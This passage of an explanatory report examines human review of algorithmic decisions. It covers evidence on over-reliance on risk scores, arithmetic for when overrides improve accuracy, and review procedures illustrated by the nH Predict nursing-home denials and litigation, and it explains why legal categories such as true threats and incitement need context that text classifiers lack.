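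Judges as a group probably don't over-rely on risk scores, but this is less certain in individual cases. If a score led a judge to detain a harmless person they would have released, and to release someone they would have detained, the number detained would stay the same. Frequent overrides don't rule out over-reliance either, because a judge may override the right recommendations and accept the wrong ones.

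### Why courts and experiments give different results

The most likely explanation is that judges have much more information. An online participant sees a short profile and a score, while a judge may also have a police report, arguments from two lawyers and a recommendation from the prosecutor. One study from the 1970s found that judges setting bail relied almost entirely on the prosecutor, whatever else they said they considered. A score can do little to change a decision that already depends so heavily on someone else's view.

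Agarwal and colleagues tested the value of extra information directly by giving radiologists contextual information, which helped. In the admissions experiment, officers had essays and recommendation letters that the models either weren't given or couldn't process in the same way. A reviewer who has only the system's data is closer to the online participants, even if she has years of experience.

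Workload probably matters too. Lee and colleagues note that people in laboratory studies rely more on the first number they see when they have little time. The studies of judges are weak evidence that a doctor who denies a claim in 1.2 seconds, or a benefits officer with under two minutes per file, will resist a bad score.

Expertise offers less protection than one might expect. In addition to the mammography results, there is evidence that judges are poor at ranking the riskiest defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found that judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as people with a predicted risk of 48%. They tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to detain low-risk people whose current charge was serious. A judge who ignores a score may therefore be relying on a less accurate assessment of risk.

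Unlike a participant in an online study, a judge also has to answer for her decisions. If she releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the newspapers may name her, but few people will ever learn that she jailed someone who would have been harmless. That gives her a reason to override recommendations for release. In another job, accountability could lead an employee to agree with the system to protect herself, if she must justify every disagreement.

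Seeing a score can also change how much weight people give to risk. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS summary of a talk on joint work with Green, reports that participants in experiments on pretrial release and lending became more averse to risk when they saw risk assessments. A lender who sees "15% chance of default" beside every application may start refusing people she would previously have accepted, even if she had always estimated the risk correctly. Better predictions would then lead to decisions that the lender's policy didn't call for.

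### Uneven overrides

Reviewers can make unequal decisions even when a system treats two groups alike, if they respond to its outputs differently for each group. In Green and Chen's experiment, when the model's prediction was higher than the average unaided estimate, participants moved their estimates 68% of the way towards the prediction for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants. When the prediction was lower, the two figures were almost the same.

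Participants' estimates were also higher than the model's more often for Black defendants (30.0% of predictions) than for white defendants (22.0%). They were lower than the model's in 29.2% of predictions about Black defendants and 37.2% of those about white defendants.

Much of this difference seems to come from double-counting. The model's prediction already counted previous arrests and convictions, but participants who saw a long record in the profile raised their estimates further. Because the Black defendants had longer records on average, this mistake raised the risk estimates for them more often. After controlling for these other details, Green and Chen found no significant link between race itself and departures from the model's prediction. Race did still affect how strongly a higher prediction influenced participants.

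When the model's prediction was higher, it raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. This difference of about one point would rarely change an individual decision, but it could matter across thousands of cases close to a threshold.

According to Lee and colleagues, Albright (2019) found that Kentucky judges overrode the recommended default in favour of harsher bail conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, which widened racial disparities in detention. The evaluation summarised by Green and Chen found that the state's risk assessments had no effect on racial disparities. Both findings could be true if judges' decisions produced a larger racial gap than following the recommendations would have, but no larger than the gap before the reform.

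In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found that departures from the tool's advice led to longer sentences for Black defendants. By contrast, the randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment found no significant effect on error rates for any racial group. In Allegheny County, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that hotline workers narrowed the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children from 20% under the tool alone to 9%.

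Overrides may reduce a system's bias or make it worse, so an organisation should count them separately for each group and, within each group, distinguish those that help the person from those that hurt them. If reviewers override 10% of the outputs for both groups, but usually in favour of one and against the other, comparing the override rates alone won't reveal the difference.

### When review makes decisions more accurate

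For a yes-or-no decision, simple arithmetic shows how good a reviewer must be. Suppose a system is right with probability *a*, and a reviewer checks every output. She overrides right outputs at rate *o* and wrong ones at rate *c*. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output always gives the right one. The accuracy after review is

a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c

Here a(1 − o) is the share of cases in which the system was right and she left the output alone, and (1 − a)c is the share in which it was wrong and she corrected it. Review improves on the system only if she corrects more outputs than she spoils:

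(1 − a)c > a × o

If a system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and a reviewer overrides 5% of those right outputs, she introduces 45 errors. To improve on the system's 90% accuracy, she must correct more than 45 of its 100 errors. Correcting 30 would lower accuracy to 88.5%, while correcting 60 would raise it to 91.5%.

The table shows the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer must catch just to break even.

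| Accuracy of the system | If she overrides 1% of right outputs | If she overrides 5% | If she overrides 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5% | 7.5% | 15% |
| 80% | 4% | 20% | 40% |
| 90% | 9% | 45% | 90% |
| 95% | 19% | 95% | Impossible |
| 99% | 99% | Impossible | Impossible |

A reviewer can easily improve a poor system, but a very accurate one has few errors for her to correct and many correct outputs that she could override. If the system is right 99% of the time and she overrides 2% of its correct outputs, accuracy falls even if she catches every error.

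Put more simply, the condition is that more than half of her overrides must be correct. An organisation can check this by establishing the right answer in a sample of the cases where she disagreed with the system, without first knowing the system's accuracy. The check is harder in a bail court, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

A reviewer who overrides right and wrong outputs at the same rate makes decisions worse whenever the system is right more than half the time. Some people may do even worse. Lee and colleagues report that in a study by Sele and Chugunova (2024), people monitoring automated recommendations were less likely to intervene on the least accurate ones.

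The rates *o* and *c* depend on the reviewer's working conditions as well as their ability. For instance, the official who checked Sarah Khan's benefit claim could hardly have caught the mistaken match without the hiring form.

Overall accuracy can also rise while accuracy for one group falls. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time for each of two groups of 500 people, and a reviewer corrects 60% of its errors in both. She also overrides 2% of the correct outputs in the first group and 10% in the second. Accuracy rises to 94.2% for the first group and falls to 87% for the second. Overall accuracy rises slightly, to 90.6%, so a manager who looked only at that figure would think the review was working.

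### What the accuracy test leaves out

The formula gives every error the same weight, which can produce absurd results. In the fraud example, only about 8% of the 10,890 flags are correct. A reviewer who cleared everyone flagged without opening a file would raise accuracy to 92%, but would let all 900 fraudsters among them go.

To allow for unequal costs, multiply each side of the condition by the harm involved. Review is worthwhile, leaving aside its cost, if

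(1 − a)c × harm from leaving a wrong output in place > a × o × harm from overriding a right one

Suppose a careful reviewer clears 80% of the 9,990 honest people in the fraud queue (7,992) and mistakenly clears 10% of the 900 fraudsters (90). That is about 89 honest people cleared for each fraudster missed, which is surely a good trade-off for ordinary benefit fraud. If the flags were for threats of violence, the answer would be less obvious, because one missed attack could be worse than 89 unnecessary police visits.

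An organisation has to decide how to compare the two kinds of harm before it can judge whether its reviewers are doing well, and it should tell them what it has decided.

The formula also leaves out the value of hearing the person affected. A claimant who loses a benefit may want to explain her circumstances to someone who can act on them, and to learn which fact decided the case. This can matter to her even if the reviewer agrees with the system's result. It is one reason data protection law gives people a chance to state their views as well as a right to human intervention. But an interview takes staff time, and the claimant gains much less from it if nothing she says would change the official's decision.

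## Reaching a decision and being free to disagree with the system

Two reviewers with the same file and the same score can reach different decisions because one of them read the score first, or because one would get into trouble for disagreeing with it. An organisation can control both by setting the order in which reviewers work through a case and by making sure that nobody loses their job over a well-founded override.

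### The decision procedure

Suppose a health insurer is paying for Margaret Hall, 82, to recover in a nursing home after hip surgery. Software has predicted a stay of 17 days, and on day 16 a reviewer has to decide whether the insurer should keep paying. The table shows how the reviewer could make that decision. The times are assumptions, chosen to add up to the 20-minute review in the fraud example.

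| Step | What it guards against | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| State the question under the rule | Answering the question the software was built for | 1 |
| Read the evidence | Missing a fact that the system never had | 10 |
| Write a provisional view | Reading the evidence in the light of the score | 2 |
| Look at the score | Missing a pattern that the system picked up | 1 |
| Explain any difference | Giving up a sound view, or clinging to a bad one | 2 |
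| Decide | Letting the software's default stand | 1 |
| Record the reasons | A decision that nobody can check later | 3 |

The first step is easy to skip. Mrs Hall's plan comes under Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. Medicare pays for a nursing home only if, among other things, the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can in practice get it only as an inpatient there, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The software predicts how long she will stay, based on similar patients. A reviewer who starts from the prediction will tend to ask why Mrs Hall should need longer than those patients did, but the rule doesn't require her to differ from them.

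If the score and the reviewer's provisional view differ, her next step should depend on why. If the system used a fact she overlooked, such as an earlier fall, she should go back to the file. If she knows something that wasn't in the system's data, such as that Mrs Hall lives alone up two flights of stairs, she has a good reason to override the score. If both are based on the same facts but weight them differently, she should usually move towards the score, since the model's weighting is probably better.

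Four of the steps are mostly writing and take eight minutes per flag in total. For the 10,890 monthly flags in the fraud example, that comes to 1,452 hours a month, or the work of about 13 of the 33 reviewers. Managers will be tempted to cut these steps first. That may be reasonable when a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse, but not when someone is about to lose their income or care.

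### Judging before seeing the score

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. They asked 199 people to choose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. People who already enjoyed demanding thinking benefited most. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced reliance on wrong suggestions most, so an organisation that chooses a design by asking staff what they like could pick one that is less effective at preventing errors.

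In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with help from an AI, which is closer to real decisions about care than choosing an ingredient. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording an answer first didn't make them take longer overall, so the two minutes in the table may be too high.

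Judging first therefore seems to make people more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. Suppose a system is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and reviewers who see the score first correct 30% of its errors and override 2% of its right outputs, so they get 912 cases right. If judging first raises those rates to 50% and 5%, they correct 20 more errors but get only 905 cases right. With a system that is right in 700 cases, the same change raises the total from 776 to 815. Judging first is most useful when the system is often wrong or when following a wrong output does far more harm than overriding a right one.

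Reviewers can't be fully independent if they see only flagged cases, because the flag is already a hint. The agency in the fraud example could mix in some unflagged files and hide which are which. Each unflagged file takes 20 minutes to review, but the agency needs to check a sample of them anyway.

### Explanations of the output

Many vendors offer an explanation with each score, such as a list of the factors that raised it. The evidence is mixed on whether these explanations help reviewers spot mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, and did not improve results compared with showing the answer alone.

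Even a full view of the model can hinder a reviewer. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Those who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes, probably because they had more to take in.

Explanations can help if they make an answer quicker to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues gave people mazes to solve with an AI. People relied less on the AI's wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made it easy to see whether the suggested route ran into a wall.

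A useful explanation would point a real reviewer to something she can look up. "Earnings of £1,450 in the payroll record for February" lets her check that record, where she may find another woman's date of birth. "Earnings pattern: high influence" gives her nothing to check and may only make the flag sound more convincing. She should see either kind of explanation after writing her provisional view.

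### A second reviewer who works blind

A second reviewer is most useful when she doesn't know what the first one decided. Suppose each misses 40% of the system's errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 16%. If the second sees that the first approved the output, and so misses 80% of the errors the first missed, 32% will get through, a small improvement on one reviewer's 40% for twice the cost.

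After the 2004 train bombings in Madrid, the FBI ran a fingerprint from a bag of detonators through its database, which returned 20 candidates. An examiner matched the print to the fourth, an Oregon lawyer called Brandon Mayfield, and colleagues who knew of his conclusion confirmed it. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before Spanish police identified an Algerian man as the source. The US Department of Justice's inspector general recounts the case in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

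Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) then used the scandal in a small experiment, *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*. They gave each of five experienced examiners a pair of prints and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched. The prints actually came from the examiner's own past work, and he had declared them a match years earlier. Four of the five changed their minds. Five people are too few to show how common this is, but it's striking that a remark about someone else's conclusion could lead experts to reverse their own.

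A second review of every case would double the agency's staff. It could instead review only the cases where the first reviewer wants to stop a benefit. With the careful reviewer from the previous section, there would be 2,808 such cases a month, 1,998 of them involving honest people, and the agency would need eight or nine more reviewers. If the second reviewer did as well as the first and her mistakes were unrelated to the first's, she would clear about 1,600 of those honest people, along with 81 fraudsters. The agency would have to mix in some cases that the first reviewer had cleared, or the second would know the first's view as soon as a file arrived. It would also need someone to settle disagreements.

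A large Swedish trial suggests that organisations can greatly reduce reviewers' workload by choosing which cases get a second reader. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on over 105,000 women. In one group, an AI sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, while in the comparison group two radiologists normally read every scan. The AI group had 44% fewer readings, and its radiologists found 29% more cancers. Those radiologists could also see the AI's score and marks, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the choice of scans for second reading. It also didn't test whether second readers should work blind.

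### Reasons for agreeing

Many organisations require a reason only when a reviewer overrides the system. This makes agreeing quicker, which tired reviewers with long queues will notice. In the fraud example, 9,990 of the 10,890 flags are wrong. If each explanation takes three minutes, reviewers who decided every case correctly would spend about 500 hours a month explaining why they had cleared honest people, work they could avoid by agreeing with every flag.

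A reason for agreeing also helps an auditor tell a careful reviewer from one who never opened the file. In a simple case, one sentence naming the deciding fact is enough. If software drafts that sentence, however, the record shows only what the software produced.

The records below are for the same decision about Mrs Hall, in which the reviewer agrees with the prediction.

| | Empty record | Adequate record |
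|---|---|---|
| Question | "Continued stay review" | "Does she still need daily skilled care that she can in practice get only in a nursing home?" |
| Evidence | "Notes reviewed" | "Physiotherapist, 11 June: walks 60 metres with a frame, managed four steps safely two days running, now needs two sessions a week. Nurse, 12 June: wound closed, no drip. Daughter, by phone: lives with her and is home all day." |
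| Evidence the other way | None | "Pain of 6 out of 10 on the stairs on 10 June. Down to 3 on 12 June with tablets." |
| Provisional view | None | "No longer needs daily skilled care. Written at 10:14." |
| Prediction | "17 days" | "17 days, opened at 10:15. Matches the provisional view." |
| Decision | "Criteria not met. Agree." | "Stop paying after day 17, because home visits will cover the remaining therapy. Keep paying if the visits can't start the next day." |

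The adequate record could still be wrong, and a reviewer could write good reasons for a decision she had actually based on the score. The two times make that harder, provided the software sets them and hides the prediction until she has saved her view. The record also gives Mrs Hall's family specific reasons they can dispute. If the daughter has just taken a full-time job, for example, they can say so. The empty record would fit almost any patient, including one who couldn't dress herself.

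### Frances Walter's 16.6 days

In 2019 Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin, went into a nursing home with a shattered left shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. A program called nH Predict estimated she would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day because it had concluded that she could return to the apartment where she lived alone. Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported her story in a 2023 series for the health news site STAT, collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*.

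Her medical notes from that June recorded pain at the top of the scale. She couldn't dress, get to the bathroom or push a walker without help. Two days before the insurer issued the denial, a medical director at naviHealth cited the 16.6 days in asserting that she had recovered enough that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. NaviHealth makes nH Predict and managed nursing-home care for the insurer.

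Walter appealed, and more than a year later a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her thousands of dollars for over three weeks of treatment. By then she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance for people with little money. She died in late 2022. Security Health Plan told STAT that privacy law prevented it from discussing her case.

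nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of 6 million earlier patients. Several former employees told STAT that they found it helpful for understanding what a patient was likely to need. But the estimate is an average, and many patients need longer than average. Past stays also reflect more than medical need. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, pointed out that people leave nursing homes early because they can't afford to stay, and a model trained on their records will predict short stays for others like them.

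A reviewer following the procedure above would have started with the notes. Help with dressing isn't skilled care in itself, so the reviewer would also have had to find out what nursing or therapy Walter still needed each day, and whether Walter, who lived alone and had one working arm, could get it at home. The reviewer could have treated the 16.6-day estimate as a reason to review the case, but couldn't have used it to settle either question.

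The conflict was even plainer in the case of Dolores Millam, which involved a much larger insurer, UnitedHealthcare. Her doctor had ordered her to keep weight off a broken leg for at least six weeks, but the algorithm predicted a stay of 15 days. The insurer stopped paying a few days after the predicted date, while staff were still moving her with a mechanical lift. Her bill reached almost $40,000 before a judge ordered payment in full.

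### The 1% target

UnitedHealth Group, which owns UnitedHealthcare, bought naviHealth in 2020. Internal documents obtained by STAT show that in 2022 naviHealth set its case managers a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the length nH Predict projected. In 2023 it lowered the limit to less than 1%. These targets came after Walter's case, so they can't explain it.

naviHealth calculated the figure across all of a case manager's patients. One manager told STAT about a list of 27 patients. If nH Predict had projected 17 days for each, they would have had 459 days between them and a margin of about four and a half. In testimony to a Senate inquiry, an association of nursing homes described a patient with a predicted stay of 13.2 days who needed another 16 days of intravenous medicine. One patient like that would use up the whole margin more than three times over, and would break the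 older 3% target as well.

The case manager could then meet the target only if other patients left early. Short stays counted towards it even when the patient soon went back to hospital, so a patient readmitted on day 3 would have helped the figures by 14 days.

Former staff said they could be disciplined for missing the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including this one, and for late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload. Others said managers asked whether staff who repeatedly sought longer stays needed retraining. A training document suggested that when a nurse argued that a patient wasn't safe to leave, case managers point to the comparison with similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?"

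naviHealth says the target drew on company-wide data and was one of several measures. According to its spokesperson, missing it only led supervisors to look for the reasons, and they didn't apply it to any individual patient's care. The company has a fair point that someone needs to watch the length of stays, since nursing homes have a history of keeping patients longer than necessary to earn more. But a supervisor could do that by reading a sample of the long cases. A margin of 1% is far too narrow for something as variable as recovery from a stroke or a broken hip, even if no one ever lost a job over it.

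### Does nH Predict decide?

The company has consistently denied that nH Predict decides coverage. A spokesperson said its predictions "are estimates only", according to KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*. UnitedHealth Group said in its February 2026 court filing that about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that care is necessary, according to the filing, one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, examines the case individually and decides "without relying on nH Predict".

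According to the same filing, coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient's need for care, though they choose the final date. This gives the tool some influence even if every doctor ignores it. A patient reviewed on day 16 can lose coverage on day 17, which probably couldn't happen if the review were on day 30. Walter's record is also hard to reconcile with the idea that doctors never relied on the estimate, although it dates from 2019 and concerned a different insurer.

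The dispute is now before a federal court in Minnesota. The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle, sued UnitedHealth in November 2023 with other patients and families. Walter's family isn't among them. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims continue. Those claims concern whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

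In March 2026 the plaintiffs won access to much of the evidence they need. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its makers designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care. It can withhold the source code and underlying data, but the records on staff incentives are probably better evidence of how people used the prediction than the code is.

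The order cites a Senate report that found UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict. It started using both in 2019, so we can't tell from this how much of the increase was due to the software. The court postponed the main question, which is whether the company uses nH Predict to decide coverage.

The "90% error rate" that posts about the case often attribute to nH Predict comes from the lawsuit and is the share of challenged denials that were reversed, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If so, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong.

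The case is still some way from trial. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. On 1 September the same magistrate judge extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and asked both sides to propose changes to other dates (Elkins (2026), in *Scheduling Order*), so the trial may well be delayed. Three days later, UnitedHealth Group denied liability and noted that the court had not certified a class (*Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*, 2026).

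Since January 2024, federal rules have required insurers in the private part of Medicare to base these decisions on the individual's circumstances. The agency that runs Medicare told STAT that insurers may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay, but can't end payment on the prediction alone and must first have a qualified clinician reassess the patient.

### What authority requires

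A reviewer with real authority can change the outcome, and her change takes effect. According to UnitedHealth, coordinators could do this in one direction, by approving more care. But former staff told STAT that physicians refused most of their requests for longer stays, and that in 2021 they did so even for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. An organisation can settle such a disagreement by counting in its own records how often reviewers' decisions to keep paying took effect.

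The reviewer also needs protection from being penalized for disagreeing with the system. Managers shouldn't judge her by how often she agrees with it, or by a target derived from its predictions. A minimum override rate would be no better, because it would force her to disagree with some correct outputs. It's fairer to check a sample of her decisions, including agreements, by having someone who doesn't know what she decided work out the right answers. This protection shouldn't prevent her manager from acting if she turns out to be bad at the job.

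Training should cover the errors the system typically makes. UnitedHealth says new medical directors receive eight to twelve weeks of training, including practice in applying Medicare's criteria. That is substantial, but a doctor can know the criteria without knowing when nH Predict tends to be wrong. She would need examples, such as patients who developed an infection in the second week or had nobody at home. An organisation has to measure a tool's errors before it can teach staff to recognise them, and the company couldn't point STAT to any peer-reviewed study of how well the predictions matched patients' outcomes.

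Finally, a reviewer needs someone to appeal to when she thinks a decision is wrong and can't change it herself. When naviHealth staff complained about one physician in 2021, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing", and told them to keep documenting their cases. A senior manager later said that the company hadn't known about the complaints, and that it trains physicians to read every document. If both accounts are true, the complaints never reached anyone who could act on them. An effective appeal would go to a clinician outside the reviewer's own chain of management, who could reverse the decision and would have to rule within a day or two. The insurer would keep paying until the clinician ruled.

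### Who takes the blame

An organisation that denies its reviewers this authority may still hold them responsible when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, she argues, the nearest person often absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Designers, managers and software share control, but people tend to blame the last person to operate the system.

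One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, letting coolant escape. The operators thought the valve had closed because of a light in the control room, but the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts blamed the operators, though they had read the panel in the natural way.

Human review can put people in the same position. A doctor who signs a denial after seconds of work has her name on it, although someone else chose her caseload. Lynch recalled that when patients' relatives screamed at her, she would tell them that she was only a messenger and that a physician made the decision. The physician could say that the coordinator had assembled the file, and the executives who set the 1% target never had to meet the family.

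Elish's argument doesn't excuse everyone who makes the final decision. The Fargo detective who sought a warrant against Angela Lipps could have looked for other evidence first, as the West Fargo police evidently thought necessary. Reviewers would also have less reason to read carefully if they knew they could never be blamed. A fair inquiry would ask what the reviewer could see, how long she had and what would have happened to her if she had disagreed. The mistake is largely hers if she had the notes, the time and the freedom to override the system. But if she had two minutes and a target to meet, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever set them. The organisation should record who that was alongside her decision.

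## Legal categories that a classifier cannot settle

A reviewer can settle some questions by finding the right document. The hiring form in Sarah Khan's case showed that the warehouse worker was a different woman, and anyone who read it would have agreed. No document can show in the same way that a post is a threat, an incitement to violence or terrorist content. Each of these legal categories has several elements, or conditions, that must all be met. Some concern the words themselves, but others concern what the writer intended, who read the post and what those readers were likely to do.

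A post's legal category can also depend on its purpose. The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content online exempts material that people share for educational, journalistic, artistic or research purposes. The same execution video could be terrorist content on a recruiter's account but exempt on a newspaper's.

### True threats in American law

The US Constitution protects most speech, including much that is hateful, but not "true threats". A true threat conveys a serious intention to commit unlawful violence, unlike a joke or an exaggeration. A post can be a true threat even if the speaker has no plan to hurt anyone and never would, because the law also protects people from the fear that threats cause.

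In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court considered what a speaker has to know about how his messages come across. Billy Counterman had sent a stream of online messages to Coles Whalen, a Colorado musician, and a state court convicted him of stalking. Prosecutors had to show that the messages would cause a reasonable person serious emotional distress and had caused Whalen such distress, but not that Counterman had any idea of their effect. The Supreme Court held that this wasn't enough. According to MTSU's *Counterman v. Colorado*, the state must show recklessness, meaning that the speaker "consciously disregarded a substantial risk that his communications would be viewed as threatening violence".

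According to the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*, the court accepted that this makes some prosecutions harder, but it wanted to avoid frightening people out of lawful speech. Even the justices disagreed about what makes a threat punishable. Five joined the main opinion, two agreed with only part of it and two dissented.

| Element | Evidence a reviewer needs | Does a text classifier receive it? |
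|---|---|---|
| The message conveys a serious intention to harm someone | The whole conversation, how the two people know each other, how the recipient understood it | Usually only the message |
| The harm is unlawful violence | The exact words, and the meaning of any slang or private reference | Mostly |
| The speaker was aware of the risk that others would see a threat, and went ahead | Earlier messages, complaints or blocks by the recipient, the speaker's explanation | No |
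| Any further condition in the statute, such as the recipient's distress in Colorado | The recipient's account, and the number and dates of the messages | No |

Counterman's messages show how much this evidence matters. One asked whether Whalen wanted anything from the store, which a classifier would presumably score close to zero. But Whalen had repeatedly blocked him, and each time he opened a new account and wrote again. A platform could, and probably should, give its software the number of blocks, but a person would still have to decide what he understood them to mean.

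### The six Rabat factors

Incitement is speech that urges other people to act. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. In October 2012, experts meeting in Morocco adopted a six-part test for recognising such incitement, published in the UN human rights office's *Rabat Plan of Action* (OHCHR, 2012). According to a summary from ICLRS (2022), a centre for law and religion, a statement should meet all six parts before it counts as a crime.

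| Factor | Evidence a reviewer needs | Does a text classifier receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Context: the social and political situation at the time | Recent local events, including any violence against the group | No |
| Speaker: their standing with the audience | Who runs the account, and what position they hold | Rarely |
| Intent: whether they meant to turn the audience against the group | Their other posts, their dealings with followers, their explanation | No |
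| Content and form: how direct and provocative the speech was | The full text, images and tone | Yes |
| Extent: how public the speech was and how far it spread | Views, shares, repetition, whether the audience could act on it | Rarely, although the platform has most of the figures |
| Likelihood of harm, including how soon | Events on the ground, and how people responded to the speaker before | No |

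The post alone therefore gives a classifier good evidence on only one of the six factors. Words that carry little risk in a stable democracy can be much more dangerous elsewhere. Training may give a large language model some information about a country's politics, but the model could easily miss a riot that happened yesterday. The UN refugee agency (UNHCR) uses a version of the same test, and its *Hate speech severity assessment* warns that whoever applies the test needs a deep understanding of the local language, culture and politics.

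The Rabat test also requires more intent than the American law of threats. The speaker must advocate hatred and incite others, and merely circulating the material is not enough, according to Media Defence's *Module 6*. Someone who reposts a call to burn down a mosque in order to condemn the call does not meet the intent requirement, even though the post contains every word of the original. Recklessness doesn't meet it either, although it is enough for a true threat under American law. American law on incitement also requires more than recklessness, because the US Supreme Court wants to protect political advocacy, which can come very close to incitement.

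### The same words under German law

Section 130 of Germany's criminal code punishes incitement to hatred. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) lays out the three elements of the main offence as a tree of yes-or-no questions. The speaker must incite hatred or call for violent or arbitrary measures, the target must be a protected group or a member of one, and the statement must be "suited to causing a disturbance of the public peace".

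One post in his study used the slang term "potatoes" for ethnic Germans, called them subhuman and said they deserved to be wiped out. The post meets the first two elements because it calls for violence and Germans count as a national group. In his analysis, it fails the third because Germans are the majority in Germany and face no realistic threat of exclusion. He therefore concludes that the post is not a crime under this provision, though he calls the case contested and another lawyer might disagree. An American court would instead ask whether the writer meant to cause immediate violence and was likely to succeed.

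Violent language also covers several acts. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), an entry in a German research competition, uses separate labels for expressing a wish to commit violence, calling on others to commit it, approving of it and glorifying it. Only expressing a wish to commit violence resembles a threat, and only calling on others to commit it is plainly incitement. A reviewer who receives all four under the single label "violence" must first work out which law could apply.

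### One post, read twice

Suppose Ray Doyle owns a garage in Ohio. At two in the afternoon, Kevin Marsh writes on the garage's public page, "I know what time you lock up, Ray. Tonight you pay for what you did to my mother." A classifier gives the post a threat score of 0.91, and a reviewer at the platform has to decide whether it is a true threat.

She first reads the post on its own. Then she reads the thread and learns that the garage had charged Marsh's mother $1,400 for brakes it never fitted. Doyle had replied that he would refund the money if someone brought the receipt before he locked up at six. Marsh has no history of contacting Doyle, and says he was angry and was referring to the refund. Doyle says he understood the post that way.

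| Element | On the text alone | With the conversation, history and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Serious intention to harm | Probably met: he names a grievance, a time and a place | Not met: "pay" refers to the refund that Doyle had offered |
| Unlawful violence | Unclear: the post only implies it | Not met |
| Awareness of the risk | Impossible to judge | Weak: strangers might misread the post, but Doyle knew about the refund |

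The post is not a true threat, but the reviewer might still ask Marsh to reword it, because other customers can't be expected to read the whole thread.

If Doyle had answered, "Is that a threat?" and Marsh had replied, "Take it how you like," with a photograph of Doyle's house, Marsh's explanation about the refund would be much harder to believe. Marsh would also have known that Doyle might fear violence and would have made that fear worse, so the reviewer could reasonably find all three elements met. The first post contains the same 18 words in both versions, so a classifier that receives only those words would give it 0.91 both times.

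The reviewer has to act before six o'clock. If she can't reach either man in time, she can hide the post and warn Doyle without first deciding whether Marsh has committed a crime. She should also check Marsh's explanation against the thread and the receipt, because a man who did mean violence would have good reason to mention the refund.

### How well language models do

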